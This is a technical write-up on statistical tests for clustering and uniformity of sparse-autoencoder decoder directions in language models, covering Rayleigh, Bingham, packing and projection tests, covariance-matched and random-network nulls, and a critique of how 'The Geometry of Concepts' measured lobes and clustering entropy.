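- The standardised Bingham statistic is about −n/2, because the squared cosines are far smaller than 1/d. The usual test rejects only for large positive values.
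- The packing statistic is about −4 log n + log log n, because no two directions are close. This too is in the tail that the usual test ignores.

Jiang and Pham's test rejects the null hypothesis because almost all the cosines take one value, when they should be spread around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. The gap between the observed and expected distribution functions is close to one half.

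The Bingham and packing tests fail here only because they are one-sided. A two-sided version of either would reject easily, but using both tails does not help the Rayleigh test. The example also requires n² to be smaller than d, which in 2,304 dimensions means n below 48, so it could apply to a small set of labelled latents but not to a full dictionary. With 16,384 directions drawn from the 2,305 caps, each cap would hold about seven directions with pairwise cosines of almost 1, and the packing test would reject easily.

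Another of their examples is more plausible for neural networks. Each coordinate is drawn independently from a heavy-tailed symmetric distribution with infinite variance, and the vector is then scaled to length one. A few coordinates dominate each direction, so most pairs are even closer to perpendicular than uniformly random directions are, but a few are unusually close or nearly opposite. A dictionary might look like this if each feature used only a few neurons. The Rayleigh and Bingham tests do not reliably detect this pattern, but the packing test and Jiang and Pham's test do.

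### Random and integrated projections

In 2009 Cuesta-Albertos, Cuevas and Fraiman proposed a test based on random projections. They draw a random direction γ, compute its cosine with each of the n directions, and apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to these cosines. With probability one, the distribution of the projections determines the original distribution, so in principle a single γ is enough. In practice the outcome depends on γ, so they repeat the test for k random directions, take the smallest p-value, and find its null distribution by simulation.

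With k = 50, this takes about 1.9 billion multiplications in the running example, compared with about 620 billion for the full matrix of cosines. It takes less computation because it covers so little of the space. A random γ typically has a cosine of only 1/48 with the centre of a von Mises–Fisher distribution, so the projected mean shifts by about κ/18 standard errors. That is 0.3 standard errors at κ = 5.6, where the Rayleigh test has 95% power.

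In *On a projection-based class of uniformity tests on the hypersphere*, García-Portugués, Navarro-Esteban and Cuesta-Albertos (2020) average over every possible γ instead of sampling. Their statistic is

$$n\,E_\gamma\!\left[\int_{-1}^{1}\{\hat F_\gamma(x)-F(x)\}^2\,w(F(x))\,dF(x)\right],$$

where $\hat F_\gamma$ is the distribution function of the projections onto γ, and F is its uniform counterpart. A constant weight w gives a Cramér–von Mises test. Setting $w(u) = 1/\{u(1-u)\}$ gives an Anderson–Darling test, which puts more weight on the tails. The average over γ reduces to a sum over pairs of directions of a function of their angle, so these are Sobolev tests with positive weight on every degree.

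A simulation study used samples of 100 directions in 2, 3, 4 and 11 dimensions. Against one single-peaked alternative, the random-projection test's power fell from 90% in two dimensions to 46% in eleven, while the Cramér–von Mises version fell from 93% to 62%. Against a Watson distribution, the Anderson–Darling version fell from 64% to 5.3%, barely above the 5% significance level, while the Bingham test still had 8.3% power. The study recommends the Anderson–Darling test as a general reference, partly because it performed better than most against alternatives with more than one peak.

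This advice does not extend to thousands of dimensions, where the statistic is almost the same as the Rayleigh statistic, for the same reason that the exponential statistic with small λ was earlier. In the running example, the degree-2 part of the Cramér–von Mises statistic has only about 1/40,000 of the variance of the degree-1 part. The Anderson–Darling weight increases this fraction, but it remains tiny, so the extra computation gains almost nothing.

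Jiang and Pham know of no high-dimensional theory for projection tests, and they say that existing results for Sobolev tests cover only the null and von Mises–Fisher alternatives. García-Portugués and colleagues compute p-values from a weighted sum of 50,000 chi-squared variables, and they report that this method loses a digit of accuracy at around 50 dimensions.

An analyst can also search for the most unusual line instead of averaging over all lines. Borodavka and Ebner (2023), in *A general maximal projection approach to uniformity testing on the hypersphere*, average the projections raised to a power β and maximise the squared difference between this average and its expected value over all directions γ. This is the Rayleigh test when β = 1, and when β = 2 it finds the eigenvalue of S furthest from one, which an analyst can compute exactly. For higher powers, the maximum cannot be computed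 exactly in this way, so Borodavka and Ebner approximate it by trying thousands of random directions. In ten dimensions, this approximation gave a limiting critical value of 1.485 for β = 1, where the correct value is 1.830. Random search would not work in 2,304 dimensions, so only β = 1 and β = 2 are usable there.

### Which test finds which departure

The table summarises the tests for a dictionary the size of the running example. The close-pairs column gives the number of pairs with a cosine of 0.7 that an otherwise random dictionary would need for the statistic to reach its cutoff.

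| Test | One shared direction | One stretched axis | Missing dimensions | Close pairs needed | Even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rayleigh | Best | No power | Almost none | About 570 | Only if the directions cancel out |
| Bingham, two-sided | Weak | Good | Good | About 28 | Good |
| Packing | Very weak | Very weak | Weak | 1 | Only in the lower tail |
| Jiang and Pham | Good | Moderate | Moderate | Thousands | Good |
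| Integrated projections | Close to Rayleigh | Almost none | Almost none | Hundreds | Only if the directions cancel out |

Two entries need qualifying. When there are more directions than dimensions, the eigenvalues of S are better for detecting missing dimensions than any of these tests. If the directions lie in a subspace of 2,303 dimensions, one eigenvalue is exactly zero, while the smallest in a random dictionary is about 0.39. The packing test has a 50% chance of rejecting only when about 300 dimensions are missing. For even spacing, Jiang and Pham's test detects when the distribution of cosines narrows as a whole, as in a tight frame. If training has separated only the closest pairs, the better test is the lower tail of the packing test. The largest cosine is below 0.114 in only 5% of random dictionaries.

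### A default set for SAE dictionaries

A sensible default is to run four tests against the uniform null and report an effect size with each:

- the two-sided Rayleigh test, with the mean cosine
- the two-sided Bingham test, with the effective dimension and the largest and smallest eigenvalues
- the packing test, with the number of pairs above 0.10, 0.12, 0.2 and 0.5, before and after merging near-duplicates
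- Jiang and Pham's test, with a plot of $\hat F(t) - m(t)$

Testing each at the 0.0125 level keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5%. This raises the critical value of T from 0.00012 to 0.00014. Projection tests add too little in this many dimensions to be worth including.

The plot is often more useful than the p-value of T. A weak shared direction produces a single dip centred on a cosine of zero. Anisotropy raises the curve on the left and lowers it on the right, with the extremes near −0.021 and 0.021. A surplus of close pairs leaves the curve slightly below zero far to the right, by exactly the surplus as a share of all pairs. This effect may be too small to see, so the set includes separate counts of close pairs.

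### Computing the tests for 16,384 directions

All four tests use only the directions and their cosines. Multiplying the 16,384 × 2,304 matrix of directions by its transpose takes about 620 billion multiplications, or half that if the software uses symmetry. A processor that performs 100 billion a second needs about six seconds per dictionary. Repeating this for 999 simulated dictionaries takes 1.7 hours, or about a minute on a graphics card a hundred times as fast. The limit formulas make these simulations optional for the uniform null, though running a few hundred is a good check on the code.

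The full matrix occupies about 1.1 gigabytes in single precision. An analyst can avoid storing it by working through blocks of 1,024 rows, counting each pair once. For each block, the program updates the sums of the cosines and squared cosines, the largest cosine, the counts above each cutoff and a histogram. For Jiang and Pham's test, the histogram should have a million bins with equal probability under the null, so that the result differs from the exact T by at most 0.000001. The cosines should be in single precision or better, because rounding them to 16-bit half precision can by itself shift $\hat F$ by about 0.00009, three quarters of the critical value.

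*Uniformity Tests on the Circle, Sphere, and Hypersphere*, by García-Portugués and Verdebout, provides the R package sphunif, which contains more than 35 tests. Its function unif_test can run several of them in one call. The relevant test names are Rayleigh_HD (the version standardised for high dimension), Bingham, CJ12 (the test based on extreme angles), PCvM and PAD (the integrated projection tests), and CCF09 (the random-projection test).

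The package also supplies the parts of Jiang and Pham's test. Psi_mat with the option scalar_prod = TRUE returns the cosines of all pairs, p_proj_unif gives the exact null distribution function $m(t)$, and p_Kolmogorov converts the scaled statistic into a p-value. r_unif_sph draws uniform directions for simulations. For one full dictionary, Psi_mat returns 134 million double-precision numbers, or about 1.1 gigabytes, so the block method is more practical for all 26 layers. Psi_mat gives wrong results unless the directions have length one, so the analyst should rescale them first.

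## Choosing the null model

A trained dictionary will almost always fail a test of uniformity, if only because it uses some dimensions more than others. Testing for clusters therefore requires a null model with the same anisotropy. Rejecting a null model supports a more specific conclusion when the model reproduces more of the dictionary's structure.

| Null | What it reproduces | Question |
|---|---|---|
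| Uniform | Number of directions and dimensions | Is there any structure? |
| Uniform within a subspace | Also which dimensions are in use | Is there structure beyond unused dimensions? |
| Covariance-matched | Also the mean and the spread along every axis | Is there structure beyond a shared direction and anisotropy? |
| Dictionaries from random networks | Architecture, text and SAE training | Does the structure depend on what the language model learned? |
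| Permuted labels | The whole geometry | Are features with the same label closer together than others? |

The last two rows do not quite fit on a scale from weak to strong, because they concern where the geometry comes from and what it is related to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should always report which null they used, because the question a test addresses depends on the null. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotions in a dead salmon.

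### Uniform within a subspace

If the directions lie in a subspace of k dimensions, the formulas for the uniform null still hold with k in place of d, but the chance values change a lot. With 16,384 random directions, the closest pair typically has a cosine of 0.25 in 500 dimensions, compared with 0.12 in 2,304. A pair with a cosine of 0.2 would be decisive evidence against the uniform null in 2,304 dimensions, but it is unremarkable if the dictionary uses only 500 of them.

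It is best to choose the subspace without using the directions, for example by taking the principal axes that account for 99% of the variance of the layer's activations. The analyst then projects the directions onto this subspace and rescales them to length one. If the subspace is chosen using the directions themselves, the analyst has to repeat the same selection on every simulated set.

The subspace null assumes equal spread along k axes and none along the rest. The spread in real dictionaries seems to decline gradually, as in the power law that Li and colleagues found, so this null is usually only a rough first step.

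### Matching the covariance

The covariance-matched null allows a different spread along every axis. The natural model for it is the angular central Gaussian distribution, a Gaussian with covariance Σ scaled to length one. Its maximum-likelihood estimate, known as Tyler's estimator, solves

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac dn \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i u_i^\top}{u_i^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} u_i} .$$

Because $\hat\Sigma$ appears on both sides, software starts from the identity matrix, computes the right-hand side, and repeats with the result until it stops changing. The denominators give more weight to directions along the long axes. This compensates for the scaling to length one, which shortens those vectors the most. If no axis dominates, the lengths before scaling hardly vary and the ordinary covariance matrix gives almost the same answer.

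The covariance can greatly change how many pairs of directions have high cosines by chance. Suppose that the variances of all 2,304 axes in the running example fall off as the rank of the axis to the power −0.47, the slope that Li and colleagues reported for the leading axes at layer 12. The effective dimension would then be about 1,200. A random dictionary with this covariance and no clusters would have tens of thousands of pairs with an absolute cosine above 0.10, compared with an expected 202 under the uniform null. It would also have on the order of 100 pairs above 0.15, where even one would be very unlikely under the uniform null.

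An analyst can turn the fitted model into a test with a parametric bootstrap, which compares the real dataset with artificial ones drawn from the model. One example is SigClust, a test developed for high-dimensional data such as gene measurements, which defines a single cluster as data from one Gaussian distribution. It splits the real data into two groups with the 2-means algorithm, measures how much variation remains within the groups, and does the same to data simulated from a single fitted Gaussian. The comparison is necessary because 2-means always returns two groups. If one axis of a single Gaussian cloud is longer than the others, the algorithm cuts the cloud in half across that axis. *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit* (2019) analyses this case in detail.

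SigClust's statistic does not change when the data are shifted or rotated, so the test only has to estimate the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (*Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data*, 2015). *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) showed that SigClust's original eigenvalue estimates produced far too many false positives when one eigenvalue was very large, and proposed better estimates. SigClust also has trouble with groups of very unequal size. In an example in *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023), the standard version could not confirm a split between a few outliers and the rest of the data. This is a serious limitation for SAE dictionaries, where a cluster may have 20 members out of 16,384.

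With only seven directions per dimension, estimated eigenvalues can also make the null too clustered. Even if the dictionary is uniform, its estimated eigenvalues range from 0.39 to 1.89, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts, and a bootstrap reproduces this spread as if it were real. The simulated sets then have a mean squared cosine about 14% higher than the dictionary's, a difference of about 1,150 standard deviations on the Bingham scale. Real clusters would have to overcome this difference before the test could detect them.

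### Simulating the covariance-matched null

One way to avoid estimating the true covariance is to give every simulated set exactly the same sample mean and covariance as the real directions:

1. Compute the mean $\bar u$ of the prepared directions and the covariance matrix C of their deviations from it.
2. Fill an n × d matrix with independent standard normal numbers, subtract the mean of each column, and compute the covariance matrix G of the rows.
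3. Multiply each row by $G^{-1/2}C^{1/2}$ and add $\bar u$. The simulated set now has mean $\bar u$ and covariance C.
4. Scale each row to length one. This disturbs the match slightly, so recompute the mean and covariance, correct them as in step 3, and rescale, two or three times.
5. Compute the test statistic, and repeat from step 2 until there are B simulated sets.
6. Calculate the p-value from the number of exceedances, as for the uniform null.

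Under a Gaussian distribution, all datasets with a given sample mean and covariance are equally likely, and steps 2 and 3 pick one of them at random. The p-value would therefore be exactly valid for Gaussian vectors, even though the true covariance is unknown. For unit vectors it is only approximately valid, but the approximation should be good when the effective dimension is large, because the lengths before rescaling then vary little (by about 2% at an effective dimension of 1,200). If a few axes dominate, it is safer to simulate from Tyler's estimate after shrinking its eigenvalues towards their average until the simulated sets reproduce the observed mean squared cosine.

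In the running example, each simulated set takes about 1.5 times as much computation as one under the uniform null, because of the extra matrix operations.

The Rayleigh and Bingham tests are useless against this null, because every simulated set has almost the same mean and covariance as the data. Statistics that depend on more than the covariance, such as the number of pairs above a cutoff, are useful. Jiang and Pham's test also works with the average distribution of cosines over the simulated sets in place of the exact null distribution $m(t)$. Its critical value must then come from simulation, because their limit theorem assumes uniformity.

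Neuroscientists use another suitable statistic, the angle between each vector and its nearest neighbours. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* tests whether neurons in mice fall into groups with similar responses or form a continuum. The study represents each neuron by a vector of 26 numbers, computes each vector's average angle to its k nearest neighbours, and takes the median over all neurons. It compares this median with those of 10,000 simulated sets of Gaussian vectors that have the same variance along each axis. The result was the same for every k from 1 to 10. On artificial data, the test detected clustering only when the vectors came from several Gaussian distributions.

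*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* uses a similar null but compares the real and simulated angles with a rank-sum test, which assumes that the angles are independent. This assumption fails because two vectors that are each other's nearest neighbours contribute the same angle twice. Computing one summary number from the real data and comparing it with the same number from many simulated datasets avoids this problem.

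### Why whitening needs recalibration

An analyst can also remove the covariance from the data instead of building it into the null. Whitening multiplies each centred vector by $C^{-1/2}$, so that the spread is the same along every axis. Testing the whitened directions against the uniform null is unfair, though, because the analyst computed $C$ from the same data.

After whitening, the sample covariance is exactly the identity, whereas random directions have unequal eigenvalues. Whitened directions are therefore spread more evenly than random ones and come very close to the Welch bound. In the running example, whitening a dictionary with no clusters changes the results as follows:

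- The mean squared cosine falls from 0.000434 to 0.000373, and the standardised Bingham statistic from about 0 to about −1,150.
- The largest cosine falls from about 0.119 to about 0.110, which the lower tail of the packing test would take for repulsion.
- The statistic T of Jiang and Pham rises to about 0.018, roughly 150 times its critical value.

The remedy is to whiten every simulated set with its own covariance matrix. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards at time of choice*, a study of rats, compares whitened data with independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Such a comparison makes clusters harder to detect unless the draws are whitened in the same way. The bias is roughly proportional to d/n, so it is small when there are many neurons and few dimensions, but it is 14% in the running example.

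*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows that when there are fewer vectors than dimensions, whitening can make the vectors exactly perpendicular, whatever their original arrangement. The paper criticises two earlier studies that whitened a model's unembedding vectors and reported that related concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal", have a special perpendicular structure. Using the earlier studies' code, it found the same structure for emotions, with words for joy nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The structure also appeared with untrained random unembeddings and with categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster" and "penguin". In these tests there were more vectors than dimensions, so whitening could not make everything exactly perpendicular, but in so many dimensions it came close enough to make the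 reported pattern uninformative.

### How the null absorbs real clusters

Clusters affect the covariance, so a null that matches the covariance includes part of their effect. Suppose the 16,384 directions form 100 equal clusters with random centres and a cosine of 0.5 between members of the same cluster. After subtracting the overall mean, the 100 centres span at most 99 dimensions. These dimensions contain about half of the total variance, and the effective dimension is only about 340.

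A covariance-matched simulation puts the same variance into the same 99 dimensions but spreads it smoothly, without groups. Any statistic based on the eigenvalues is therefore the same for the clustered dictionary as for the simulated ones. An analyst who used only these statistics would conclude that anisotropy explains all the structure, even though the anisotropy comes entirely from the clusters.

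Counting close pairs still reveals the difference, because the clustered dictionary has about 1.3 million pairs with cosines near 0.5, while the simulated sets have almost none above 0.35. Whitening hides much more of the clustering because it reduces the variance of each of the 99 axes to that of the other 2,205. The part of each vector that identifies its cluster then shrinks to about 4% of the squared length. The cosine within clusters falls from 0.5 to about 0.04, and it would stay near 0.04 even if the clusters were much tighter. A recalibrated test could still reject the null because there are so many pairs, but the effect would look negligible.

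How much clustering the null absorbs depends on the number and size of the clusters. One cluster of 20 directions with a cosine of 0.7 in an otherwise random dictionary keeps a cosine of about 0.4 after whitening, because 20 directions have a limited effect on the covariance. Thousands of small clusters with random centres also lose little, because they spread almost evenly over all dimensions. The null absorbs the most when there are a few dozen or a few hundred large clusters, which is roughly what researchers mean by regions for mathematics or code.

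For this reason, it is better to compute effect sizes on the original directions and to use the covariance-matched sets only as a reference. If the dictionary differs from the uniform null but not from the covariance-matched one, the analyst can say that anisotropy is enough to explain the result, but not whether clusters caused the anisotropy.

### A precedent from GPT-2

Matching the covariance has already changed one conclusion in interpretability. Researchers had found that replacing an activation of GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction, which made SAE errors look pathological. But they drew the random directions uniformly, whereas real activations vary much more along some axes than others.

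Daniel (2024) repeated the comparison on about two million tokens with a better baseline, in which each direction is the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the real ones. Moving along these directions changed the predictions far more than moving in isotropic random directions did. At layer 6, their effect was about the same as that of the SAE errors, though at other layers the two sometimes differed. The directions of individual latents always had more effect than isotropic random ones, but some had more effect than the new baseline and some had less, depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity.

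A null should differ from the data only in the property under test, and matching the covariance does not guarantee that. An earlier baseline matched the covariance, but its directions ran from the original activation to an artificial one. Moving along them partly erased the original activation, and erasing it has a large effect by itself. Taking the difference between two artificial activations avoids this problem.

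Daniel does not consider the Gaussian baseline ideal, since real activations are probably more clustered than a Gaussian. However, differences between two real activations had only slightly more effect on predictions than differences between two artificial ones, so the covariance accounted for most of the apparent special structure in this experiment. This does not show that the covariance also explains the clustering of decoder directions, but it is a good reason to check whether it does.

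### Dictionaries from random networks

SAE training can itself group vectors, and none of the nulls so far accounts for this. An analyst can test for this effect by replacing the language model with one that has random weights, training an SAE on its activations as usual, and computing the clustering statistic on the resulting dictionary. If dictionaries from random networks are just as clustered, the clustering is not evidence of anything the language model learned.

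Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several randomised versions of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The versions lead to different nulls:

- The model as it was before training. Its weights can have a very different scale from the trained ones.
- The trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. This keeps the scale but nothing else.
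- The same replacement, except that the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) keep their trained values. This also keeps whatever the model has learned about the similarity of tokens.

Heap and colleagues asked a language model to describe what each latent responds to, then scored how well the description identified the tokens on which the latent fires. In many settings, especially with larger models, latents from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained ones. However, latents in trained models fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while those in randomised models mostly responded to one or a few tokens in all layers.

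The version with trained embeddings is especially useful for testing clustering claims. If "dog" and "dogs" have similar embeddings, latents for these tokens may well have similar decoder directions even when all the later layers are random. Experiments with probes suggest that the embeddings' influence can be substantial. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and after passing through random layers they still explained about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, but a researcher who compared them only with guessing would have attributed all of the explained variance to them. In a second experiment, every layer of trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none differed significantly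 from 100 randomly initialised copies.

There is less evidence about the geometry of dictionaries. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the relations between features in SAEs from a trained and a randomised Pythia-70M and found very little similarity, much less than between different SAEs from the trained model. The geometries differ, but this result does not show which is more clustered. Borobia and colleagues found that dictionaries from a random network were closer to the Welch bound, which suggests that the trained network's feature directions are at least less evenly spread.

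Whether a random network is a demanding null also depends on the statistic. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of evaluations for SAEs, SAEs from the trained Pythia-1B did much better than those from its random version on most measures, but only slightly better on automated descriptions. The random version scored higher on one measure, which checks whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact. A clustering statistic may therefore fail to separate trained networks from random ones.

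The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 19 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, and testing all 26 layers of the running example would mean training 494 SAEs. An analyst who can train only a few should report their values next to the real one without a p-value. Randomly rotating the real activations, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists among the possible nulls, is not a workable way to reduce the computation. Rotation leaves all cosines unchanged, so an SAE trained on rotated activations should have essentially the same clusters. Training an SAE around a frozen random decoder, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, does not work either, because its decoder directions are random by construction.

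A random network also does not preserve the covariance of the real activations. The real dictionary could therefore be more clustered than the random ones simply because trained activations are more anisotropic. It makes sense to first compare each dictionary, real or random, with its own covariance-matched simulations, and then compare how much each dictionary's clustering exceeds that of its simulations.

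### Permuted labels

Many clustering claims are about meaning, for example that features for mathematics are close together. An analyst can test such a claim by keeping all the directions fixed and shuffling their labels. Suppose 500 latents in the running example have the label "mathematics". The statistic could be their average pairwise cosine, and the null distribution would come from random sets of 500 latents from the same dictionary. Anisotropy, a shared direction and even strong clusters affect the random sets as much as the labelled one, so none of these can produce a false positive by itself. The nonsense categories in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* served a similar purpose.

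Rejecting this null shows that the labels are related to the geometry, but not that the labelled features form a cluster. The average cosine would also be high if mathematical features were more common towards one end of a long axis, with no gap anywhere along it.

The labels must also come from a source other than the geometry. If an analyst finds a tight group of latents and names it after what its members have in common, a test that shuffles the labels will reject the null for any group. Near-duplicates also cause a problem, since ten copies of one feature share both a label and a direction. Merging the copies before the test, or keeping their labels together when shuffling, avoids counting the same agreement many times.

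### The spectrum in *The Geometry of Concepts*

Li and colleagues used four of these comparisons on Gemma Scope dictionaries, each of which supports a different claim: an isotropic Gaussian cloud, permuted labels, random directions, and a Gaussian with the same covariance.

The isotropic Gaussian is the null for testing the dictionary's overall shape. The power-law slopes mentioned earlier, −0.47 at layer 12 and about −0.25 at layers 0 and 24, come from fitting a line to the 100 largest eigenvalues on logarithmic scales. For 16,384 uniform directions in 2,304 dimensions, sampling alone gives a slope of only about −0.03 over the same range, so we can safely conclude that these dictionaries are anisotropic.

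Li and colleagues also found a much weaker power law in the activations than in the dictionary, so the dictionary's anisotropy does not merely reflect the covariance of the activations. Some of it may come from SAE training. Dictionaries from random networks would help settle this.

### What 954 and 74 standard deviations rule out

The paper's best-known claim is that the dictionary has "lobes", regions whose features tend to be active in the same documents. To group latents without using the geometry, Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which latents of a layer-12 dictionary fired in the same block of 256 tokens. They measured how strongly each pair of latents was associated, then applied spectral clustering, which keeps strongly associated latents together. With two groups, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. They then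 used two tests to check whether these groups matched the geometry.

In the first test, they also clustered the latents by the cosines between decoder directions. They measured the agreement between the two groupings by adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Then they shuffled the labels of the cosine-based grouping many times. The real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average after shuffling, which rules out the hypothesis that a latent's direction is unrelated to the documents in which it fires.

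The figure of 954 standard deviations is less informative about how strong the relation is. If there were two equal groups and all 16,384 latents counted, it would correspond to an adjusted mutual information of only about 0.06, with the two groupings agreeing on about 64% of the latents, compared with 50% by chance. With more groups, the same figure would imply a closer match. Near-duplicate latents would also inflate the figure, but not enough to account for it. If every latent belonged to a set of ten copies, the chance variation would be about ten times larger, and the result would still be about 95 standard deviations.

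In the second test, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict a latent's group from its decoder direction, and measured its accuracy on the 20% of latents held out from training. They then replaced the decoder directions with random unit vectors. Accuracy with the real directions was 74 standard deviations higher than with the random ones. This rules out the possibility that the classifier succeeds only because it has 2,304 coordinates.

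Covariance-matched random vectors would have done no better than the isotropic ones, because random vectors carry no information about which latents fire together, whatever their distribution. The second test therefore addresses much the same null as the first, that function and geometry are unrelated, and rejects it convincingly.

Neither test shows that the lobes are separate. Suppose the latents formed a single elongated cloud, with code at one end, prose at the other, and a steady gradation between them. Spectral clustering would cut it near the middle whether it used the documents or the cosines, the two groupings would agree, and a linear classifier would predict them well. Li and colleagues conclude that the lobes are real and not a statistical fluke, which is right if a lobe is a region where related features are more common, but more evidence is needed to show that it is a cluster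 with a boundary. An analyst could fit the classifier on half of the latents, project the other half onto the axis it finds, and check whether fewer latents fall in the middle than in covariance-matched simulations.

### Checking the clustering entropy

Li and colleagues come closest to a covariance-matched test of clustering. Their clustering entropy is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same covariance as the dictionary, minus the dictionary's estimated entropy. A Gaussian has the highest entropy for a given covariance, so any departure from it, not just clustering, makes the difference positive. They first reduce the data to the 100 largest principal components, which discards any cluster that lies mainly along the other components.

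The standard formulas for the two entropies are

$$H_{\text{Gauss}} = \frac d2\,(1+\log 2\pi) + \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\lambda_i ,$$

$$H_{\text{NN}} = \frac dn\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log r_i + \log V_d + \log(n-1) - \psi(k) ,$$

where d is now 100, $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, $r_i$ is the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour, $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one, and ψ is the digamma function. The second formula estimates the density at each point from the distance to its neighbours, so that short distances mean low entropy.

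The paper's formulas differ from these in two places. The Gaussian entropy lacks the factor of one half before the sum of logarithms. It would be correct if $\lambda_i$ were standard deviations, but the paper defines them as eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The nearest-neighbour formula shows no volume term, although the paper's "digamma term", a constant, may include it. In 100 dimensions, $\log V_d$ is about −91 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Leaving it out would lower the clustering entropy by 91 nats at every layer, which would not affect comparisons between layers.

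The missing half could affect the differences between layers. If the variances followed the reported slopes along all 2,304 axes, the printed formula would make the Gaussian entropy too low by about 322 nats at layer 12 and about 350 nats at the early and late layers, where the slope is −0.25. Layer 12 would then seem 28 nats more clustered than those layers even if the clustering were identical. The error may be only a misprint, and the code may be correct, but a reader cannot tell from the paper whether the differences reflect clustering or variances.

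The paper's conflicting descriptions of the middle layers, noted earlier, would be consistent if "reduced clustering entropy" meant the entropy of the dictionary itself, which clusters reduce. But that entropy also depends on the variances, so a low value would not be evidence of clusters without the comparison to a Gaussian.

Even with correct formulas, the nearest-neighbour entropy estimate is biased in 100 dimensions. It assumes that the density is nearly constant between a point and its nearest neighbour, but with 16,384 points the nearest neighbour is about three quarters as far away as a typical point. With k = 1, the estimate is about 15 nats too high for an isotropic Gaussian cloud of this size, and about 17 nats too high if the variances fall off with a slope of −0.47. A dictionary with no clusters would therefore have an estimated clustering entropy of about −15 to −17 nats, although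 the true value cannot be negative. Weak clustering could go unnoticed, and part of the difference between layers would come from the spectrum.

Simulated Gaussian data would correct this. For each layer, the analyst generates a few hundred covariance-matched sets of 16,384 directions, reduces each to its 100 largest principal components, and estimates its entropy with the nearest-neighbour formula, using the same k as for the real dictionary. The average simulated entropy minus the real one is a calibrated measure of clustering, and the spread of the simulated values gives its p-value. This comparison doesn't need the Gaussian formula, and a missing volume term cancels because it affects the real and simulated entropies equally.

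## Clustering models for directions

The tests covered so far give a p-value and an effect size for a whole dictionary. A clustering model estimates where the groups are, how tight they are and which directions belong to each, but it returns groups whether or not the data contain any. Fitting the model is fairly easy. Choosing the number of clusters is harder, and showing that the clusters are not artifacts of the algorithm is harder still.

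### Von Mises–Fisher mixtures

A mixture model describes each direction as the result of two random steps. The first picks one of K components, with probability $\alpha_h$ for component h. The second draws the direction from that component's von Mises–Fisher distribution, which has centre $\mu_h$ and concentration $\kappa_h$. The log-likelihood of n directions is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{h=1}^{K}\alpha_h\,c_d(\kappa_h)\,e^{\kappa_h\mu_h^\top u_i},\qquad \frac{1}{c_d(\kappa)}=(2\pi)^{d/2}\,\kappa^{1-d/2}\,I_{d/2-1}(\kappa),$$

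where $I_\nu$ is the modified Bessel function of order ν.

Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005), in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*, showed how to maximise this in high dimension with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step computes the probability that direction i came from component h, given the current parameters:

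$$p_{ih}=\frac{\alpha_h\,c_d(\kappa_h)\,e^{\kappa_h\mu_h^\top u_i}}{\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,c_d(\kappa_l)\,e^{\kappa_l\mu_l^\top u_i}}.$$

The M-step then re-estimates the parameters, counting each direction in proportion to these probabilities:

$$\alpha_h=\frac1n\sum_i p_{ih},\qquad r_h=\sum_i p_{ih}u_i,\qquad \mu_h=\frac{r_h}{\lVert r_h\rVert},\qquad \bar r_h=\frac{\lVert r_h\rVert}{\sum_i p_{ih}}.$$

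The new centre is the direction of the weighted average, and $\bar r_h$ is the mean resultant length within the component. The likelihood never decreases between rounds, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum.

The concentration is the awkward part. The best $\kappa$ solves $I_{d/2}(\kappa)/I_{d/2-1}(\kappa)=\bar r$, which has no closed solution, and numerical solvers tend to overflow in high dimension. Banerjee and colleagues wrote the ratio as a continued fraction and cut it short, which gives $1/\bar r\approx d/\kappa+\bar r$. Solving for $\kappa$ and adding a small correction that they found by experiment gives

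$$\hat\kappa=\frac{\bar r d-\bar r^3}{1-\bar r^2}.$$

In 1,000 dimensions with a true $\kappa$ of 800, this formula gives 800.13. An older textbook approximation for large $\bar r$ gives 1,121, and one for small $\bar r$ gives 777.

The same relation between $\kappa$ and $\bar r$ shows how much a component improves the fit. Relative to the uniform density, it raises the log-likelihood of its members by an average of about

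$$-\frac d2\log(1-\bar r^2)$$

each. The d in front makes even loose clusters count for a lot in high dimension. With an $\bar r$ of 0.1, the gain is 0.015 per direction on an ordinary sphere and 11.6 in the running example.

### Spherical k-means and its starting point

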